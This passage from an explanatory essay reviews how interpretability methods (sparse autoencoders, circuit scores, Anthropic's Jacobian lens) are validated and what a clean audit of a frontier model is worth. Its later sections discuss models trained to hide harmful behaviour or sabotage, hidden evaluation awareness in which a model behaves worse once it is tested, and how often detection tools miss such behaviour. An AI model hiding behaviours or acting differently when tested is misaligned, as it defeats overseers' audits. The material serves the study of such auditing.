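Chanin compared the rankings from each measure with the rankings by true quality. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are the same, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. These are the correlations with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the planted ones:

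| | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features (1, 4 or 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing scores followed true quality fairly well. They were worse at reflecting whether latents fired on the right samples, because a probe can set its own threshold and ignore weak false firings. The scores also clustered near the maximum. Probes using 16 latents recognised single features with over 99% accuracy on almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

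TPP at its usual setting was unrelated to the quality of the directions, and its correlation with firing accuracy was −0.69. As a control, Chanin repeated the test with features so rare that the SAEs were not expected to learn them. TPP should not have correlated with quality on these features, but its correlation with direction quality rose to +0.42.

SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, although its correlation of +0.65 at its usual setting looks acceptable. This is possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for a feature such as gender, while SCR switches off ten. The other nine may carry information that the classifier needs. A worse dictionary that spreads gender over ten latents would lose less of this information. This would also explain why better SAEs tended to score lower when SCR switched off hundreds of latents. Calculating the correlation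 only from imperfect SAEs could have hidden the problem.

### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

Circuit scores have a similar weakness. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested GPT-2's best-known circuit, which performs indirect object identification. Its discoverers had ablated everything outside the circuit and found that it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation and got scores from below 0% to above 100% for the same circuit.

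They list six choices a researcher must make, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, which token positions to ablate, and what to replace the original activations with. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score for the GPT-2 circuit, while ablating every position lowered it. The combination that best matched the discoverers' description of their circuit gave a typical score well over 100%.

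The circuit's score even depended on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit gets 100%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model scores the two names almost equally and the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

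Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must supply it. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name comes next. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly what the circuit is supposed to do and choosing the ablation to match. A benchmark such as MIB uses the same kind of ablation for every method so that the scores are comparable, but that ablation isn't necessarily right for every claim.

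*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly addresses a related problem, in which several circuits get perfect scores. This can happen with an OR gate like the one on which ACDC failed. If components A and B each copy the same input bit X, a circuit containing either one or both predicts the output correctly. But if X is 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving the correct circuit, which contains both. In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. The paper therefore recommends reporting every circuit that fits the evidence, along with the uncertainty and a comparison with random networks.

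### From synthetic data to language models

Small changes to the artificial activations can change the results. When Chanin repeated his test with features that fired more or less often, or that varied more in strength, SCR's correlation with direction quality at its usual setting ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. Language model activations differ from the original artificial data in many more ways, so a high correlation on that data is limited evidence that a score works on language models.

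Even sparse probing has been only partly validated. On artificial activations, the probes are trained to detect planted features or simple combinations of them. On a language model, they are trained to detect concepts that people chose, such as professions, and nobody knows whether the model represents those concepts as single features, as combinations, or in some other form. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six measures, but he could not run its 113 text datasets on artificial activations. The evidence for it is that it varied little between runs, separated very different SAEs during training, and uses a procedure similar to one that worked on planted features. As Chanin acknowledges, a score could pass all of these checks and still have biases on a language model that no one can measure without knowing the model's true features.

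## What these tests show about methods used on frontier models

An auditor who uses an interpretability method on a frontier model has no known correct answers to check the results against. Most of the evidence that the method works comes from smaller systems like those described above. Researchers use this evidence to distrust methods that failed, trust methods that passed, and choose the method that scored best. Each use assumes that the test resembles the frontier model in some way, and some of these assumptions are much better supported than others.

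### When a method fails

The argument from failure has three premises:

- The method failed the test.
- The test met the method's assumptions.
- The real model is at least as difficult for the method in every way that affects it.

If all three are true, we shouldn't trust the method on the real model.

The best evidence for this argument comes from SAEs. Several designs failed on planted features that had exactly the form SAEs assume, so SAEs should also do poorly on practical tasks, and so far they mostly have. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differ from those used in training. The SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute, and the team paused its basic research on SAEs.

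Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for settings where SAEs ought to have an advantage. They used SAEs to probe under difficult conditions, find spurious correlations and spot poor-quality datasets, but simple methods without SAEs did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that they repeatedly got promising results for SAEs, which disappeared once they found a strong baseline. They don't rule out other uses.

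In an online exchange, one critic replied that such experiments mainly test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few sensible concepts. It might not, even if SAEs found every concept correctly. So although the practical results agree with the planted-feature results, the two kinds of failure may have different causes.

The third premise is often doubtful, because a simple test can be harder than the real case in some ways. Othello boards are much denser than the activations SAEs are meant for, InterpBench's models have unusually small gradients, and MIB's addition task tests whether methods can find a carry that the models may not compute.

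A method's failure on one model will recur on another only if the second model shares the cause. ACDC's failure on the OR gate could recur in GPT-2, which has backup heads that can take over when other heads are removed. But if small gradients caused a method's poor score on InterpBench, the method might do better on an ordinary model. In controlled settings, researchers can look for the cause by changing one property at a time.

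### When a method passes

The argument from success also has three premises:

- The method passed the test.
- It passed because of particular properties of the test system.
- The real model has those properties too.

Researchers can easily check the first premise but often have to guess at the other two. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a test supports a wider conclusion only if researchers can rule out explanations that would also pass the test but fail on the target.

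A tool that finds the hidden behaviour in nine out of ten model organisms may not work on a frontier model that learned an unwanted behaviour during broad training. The tool may be detecting the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations rather than the behaviour itself. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Szablewski and colleagues' detection rates fell with more realistic training.

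*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing an interpretation on inputs where the proposed mechanism still applies but the shortcuts no longer work. For example, if a latent seems to detect deception but might only detect words such as "secretly", researchers could test it on lies without those words and on honest sentences that contain them.

A model's design can also affect how reliable patching is. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, unlike most of the models in the circuit tests described so far. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 8 to 256 or more small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues point out that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select. The output may then change because of the rerouting, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the patched activation carries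 the relevant information. A patching method could pass every test on GPT-2 and still have this problem, because GPT-2 is not a mixture of experts.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. For 110 pairs of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, they transferred directions for refusal, correctness and sentiment from one model to the other using a linear map between their residual streams. Fitting each map took only a few unlabelled prompts. How much transferred depended on which prompts they used, and across more than 16,000 runs it correlated with a score for how well those prompts covered the relevant activity. This is an unusually direct check of the third premise, although it compares ordinary language models with one another, not toy systems with frontier models.

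The following table applies the argument to each setting in turn.

| Setting | What is known | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features | Every direction and every firing | The method finds sparse, linear features when they exist | Whether a real model's features have this form |
| Compiled transformers and InterpBench | The program and the components that run it | The method can locate a small circuit | Performance on large models with ordinary weights and many overlapping circuits |
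| Arithmetic and logic | The correct output for every input | The explanation predicts the outputs and the effects of ablations | Whether a different algorithm would predict them equally well |
| Board games | The state of every square | The method can read a hidden state that the model tracks | How the model computes that state, and any concepts missing from the researchers' list |
| Spelling | The letters in every word | The method's gaps are small across a whole vocabulary | Concepts whose cases nobody can list, such as deception |
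| Language models with partly known internals | Facts about the input, plus a proposed intermediate step or a readable layer | The method finds a part of the model that has the predicted effect | Steps that nobody has thought to propose |
| Models trained to hide a behaviour | The behaviour and how often it appears | The tool and its user can find behaviours planted in this way | Behaviours that arise in other ways, and how the model produces them |
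| Random controls and perfect dictionaries | That there is nothing to find, or that the answer is perfect | The score responds to what it should measure | Whether it does so on a real model's activations |

### When one method beats another

Choosing the method with the best score requires these premises:

- Method A beat method B in the test.
- The score measures what we want the method to do.
- The differences between the test and the real model don't favour B enough to reverse the order.

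This argument can hold even if both methods do worse on the real model than in the test. If both get worse by the same amount, their order stays the same. But a change in the mix of cases can reverse that order. Suppose A finds 80% of common features and 10% of rare ones, while B finds 60% and 50%. If 90% of the features in a test are common, A finds 73% of them overall and B finds 59%. If 80% of the features an auditor cares about are rare, A finds 24% and B finds 52%.

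The second premise fails quite often. Reconstruction was a misleading score for matching pursuit SAEs, and so was faithfulness for exact patching in MIB. Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction may also be a poor guide to the practical tasks people care about.

Linear probes consistently detected labelled properties better than SAE latents in tests with planted features, board positions, first letters and harmful prompts, and the gap was large in several of them. Small gaps between similar designs have been much less reliable. For example, Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in one benchmark but not in another. A narrow win on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which method to use on a frontier model.

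### How Anthropic checked the Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, shows how developers can check a method on production models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens, but it first multiplies the activation h by a matrix J:

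lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and W converts a final-layer activation into a score for each token. J records how much the final layer changes, at the current token and at later ones, when h changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 passages of text. The result describes what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, either now or later on.

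They tested the lens on six sets of prompts, including multi-step facts, arithmetic, translation and rhymes. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted answer. The lens counted as recovering a concept "at k" if the right word was among its top k tokens in any layer. It beat the logit lens on all six sets, narrowly on two and clearly on four. It also beat the *tuned lens*, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. These scores are suitable for comparing lenses, but they somewhat overstate how well a lens would work in an audit, because an auditor wouldn't know which word to look for and could easily overlook one that ranks fifth in a single layer.

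The order reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token, with the tuned lens doing best and the Jacobian lens worst. They consider the Jacobian lens's poor prediction a strength, because a lens that anticipates the answer tends to hide the steps leading to it. Their choice of score makes sense for someone who wants to read those steps, but anyone who judged the lenses only on prediction would have rejected the Jacobian lens.

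### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether models use the concepts that appear in a readout by giving the models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. They then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

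They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing a random replacement of the same kind each time. The swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 percent. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6", so that the animal swap changes the answer without going through the animal. If so, both swaps should work at the same depth.

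In another test with 90 questions, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the concept. They split this direction into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens directions. This is strong evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses to answer these questions.

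Multi-step arithmetic provided another known sequence of results. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Patching experiments confirmed that these numbers affected the answer at about those depths.

The failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already faint in the readout, and swaps of number words failed most often. The model may handle small numbers without these directions, or its directions for numbers may not match the lens's.

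### What the lens can miss

One experiment produced a clear false negative. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 text with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue it. The model broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have been keeping track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

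The lens therefore seems to show information that a model can report or reason with flexibly, but it can miss information used in routine processing. A harmful behaviour that training had made routine might not appear in the lens. The lens also works poorly for concepts that have no single-token name. For these reasons, Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring with the lens is enough to detect misaligned plans.

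Model size could matter too. The swaps worked less often on Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, and the researchers don't know whether small models organise information the same way as larger ones. If the lens works better on larger models, Szablewski and colleagues' results on small models are weaker evidence of how well it would work on a frontier model.

### What outside researchers made of it

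Anthropic published outside reviews alongside the paper. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache accepted that the lens reveals hidden intermediate values in multi-step reasoning. Their main reservations were about the paper's comparison with conscious access in the brain. In people, information enters awareness abruptly, and they thought the paper hadn't fully shown an equivalent in Claude. They also suspected that the lens's count of about 25 concepts active at once was too high, because several tokens can describe the same idea. Later analyses by Anthropic found only about six coherent ideas and signs of an abrupt, all-or-none transition.

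Neel Nanda reviewed the work and, with two colleagues, reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He considers the swaps on multi-step questions good evidence that models store intermediate results, although on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, so he considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

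Nanda also doubts one of the safety results. Gurnee and colleagues report that suppressing directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" can increase Claude's bad behaviour in a test, which suggests that the model had recognised the test without saying so. Nanda replies that the intervention may stop the model from writing those words, which would affect its later behaviour whether or not it had recognised the test.

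Other researchers have begun to study the lens independently. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse it as an average over the model's expected future outputs and propose a change that makes it better at showing correct intermediate concepts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the lens to look for carried digits in addition problems, but warns that reading out information is not evidence that the model uses it.

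*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tests the lens on a model trained to have a known form of hidden test awareness. The lens's median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely above chance, with Anthropic's way of summarising the readout, and 0.717 with a longer list of relevant words. With the longer list, AUC ranged from about chance on a benchmark of triggers to 0.821 on ordinary user conversations. How well the lens appears to work on this model therefore depends on both the word list and the prompts.

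In an online discussion, a commenter described testing a released lens on another model organism, which silently follows hints. The lens had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. This difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so an auditor might have learned almost as much from the text alone. On control prompts without hints, the lens had an AUC of 0.591. The confidence interval, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5, although the commenter calls the result chance.

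### Proxy tasks or known answers?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team recommends measuring progress on *proxy tasks*, which researchers can test today and which resemble the problem they eventually want to solve. Detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts is one example. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only if those fail. Its disappointing results with SAEs show the value of starting with simple methods, since an SAE can seem useful when no one has compared it with a probe.

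Researchers may become good at the proxy instead of the real problem. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, endorses the team's change of direction but warns that the harder people optimise a proxy, the further it tends to drift from the original goal. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. This is a fair argument for funding some open-ended research, but it gives an auditor no reason to trust a particular tool now.

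Joshi and colleagues argue that people who deploy a method for safety need to know why it works and when it will stop working, so success on a proxy isn't enough. If an SAE-based classifier fails on new prompts, they would ask whether the training data had been varied enough to determine which features should generalise. Researchers can answer such questions in controlled settings, where they can vary the data while holding everything else fixed. Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this partly to the field's unsettled vocabulary.

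Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) argue in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that we can learn little about frontier models from controlled benchmarks such as RAVEL, InterpBench and MIB, because the tasks are so restricted. Their competition, announced in July 2026, uses 180 olympiad-level maths problems and at least eight strong models. Mathematicians have written the solution to each problem as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers and calculate the new answer. Entrants have to predict whether a model that solved the original problem will also solve most of the altered versions.

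Predicting a model's mistakes is much closer to a question a user might ask. In early tests on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. But the answer key records only the outcome, not the model's reasoning, so entrants can predict correctly without understanding that reasoning. They may also use the model's behaviour, so a winning entry might rely little on interpretability. The competition could show that a method is useful for predicting mistakes, while tests like InterpBench could help explain why a method failed.

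For many everyday purposes, a good proxy task seems a better guide than a controlled test to whether a tool is worth using. The choice is less clear for hidden behaviours, because nobody has a large collection of frontier models known to have become deceptive without anyone intending it. The closest available proxies are models that researchers have trained to hide something, but using them is also a controlled test and raises the same doubts about realism.

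### What a clean audit is worth

Even a realistic test gives results that are easy to misread when the problem is rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models hide a harmful behaviour, and a test detects 90% of the bad models and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 9 bad models and about 50 good ones, so only 9 of the 59 or so flagged models have a real problem. If the test detected only 30% of the bad models and raised just as many false alarms, only 3 of the 53 or so flagged models would have a real problem.

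| | 90% detection | 30% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 9 | 3 |
| Good models flagged | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Share of flagged models that are bad | 15% | 6% |
| Bad models that pass | 1 | 7 |
| Good models that pass | 940.5 | 940.5 |
| Risk that a model that passes is bad | 1 in 942 | 1 in 135 |

Before the test, the risk for each model was 1 in 100. With 90% detection, a clean result reduces it more than ninefold. With 30% detection, the risk falls only to 1 in 135, so a clean result is worth very little. In general, if d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is bad by

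(1 − d)/(1 − f).

This factor is about 0.11 in the first case and 0.74 in the second. The final risk also depends on how many models were bad to begin with. If half were, a model with a clean result from the weaker test would still have a 42% chance of being bad.

A second test could help sort the flagged models. If it had the same 90% and 5% rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, it would flag about 8 of the 9 bad models again, but only 2 or 3 of the good ones. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because two tools that use the same activations may make the same mistakes.

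Researchers also need enough models to estimate both rates. Even if a test raised no false alarms, researchers would need to run it on 59 benign models to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate was below 5%. The audit of models trained to sabotage Anthropic included two benign models.

The detection rate is even harder to estimate because it depends on how the hidden behaviour arose. Szablewski and colleagues succeeded with activation oracles 41% of the time overall and 11% of the time after the more realistic training. If we treat these as detection rates and keep the 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result would lower the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 160 with the 41% rate, and to 1 in 107 with the 11% rate.
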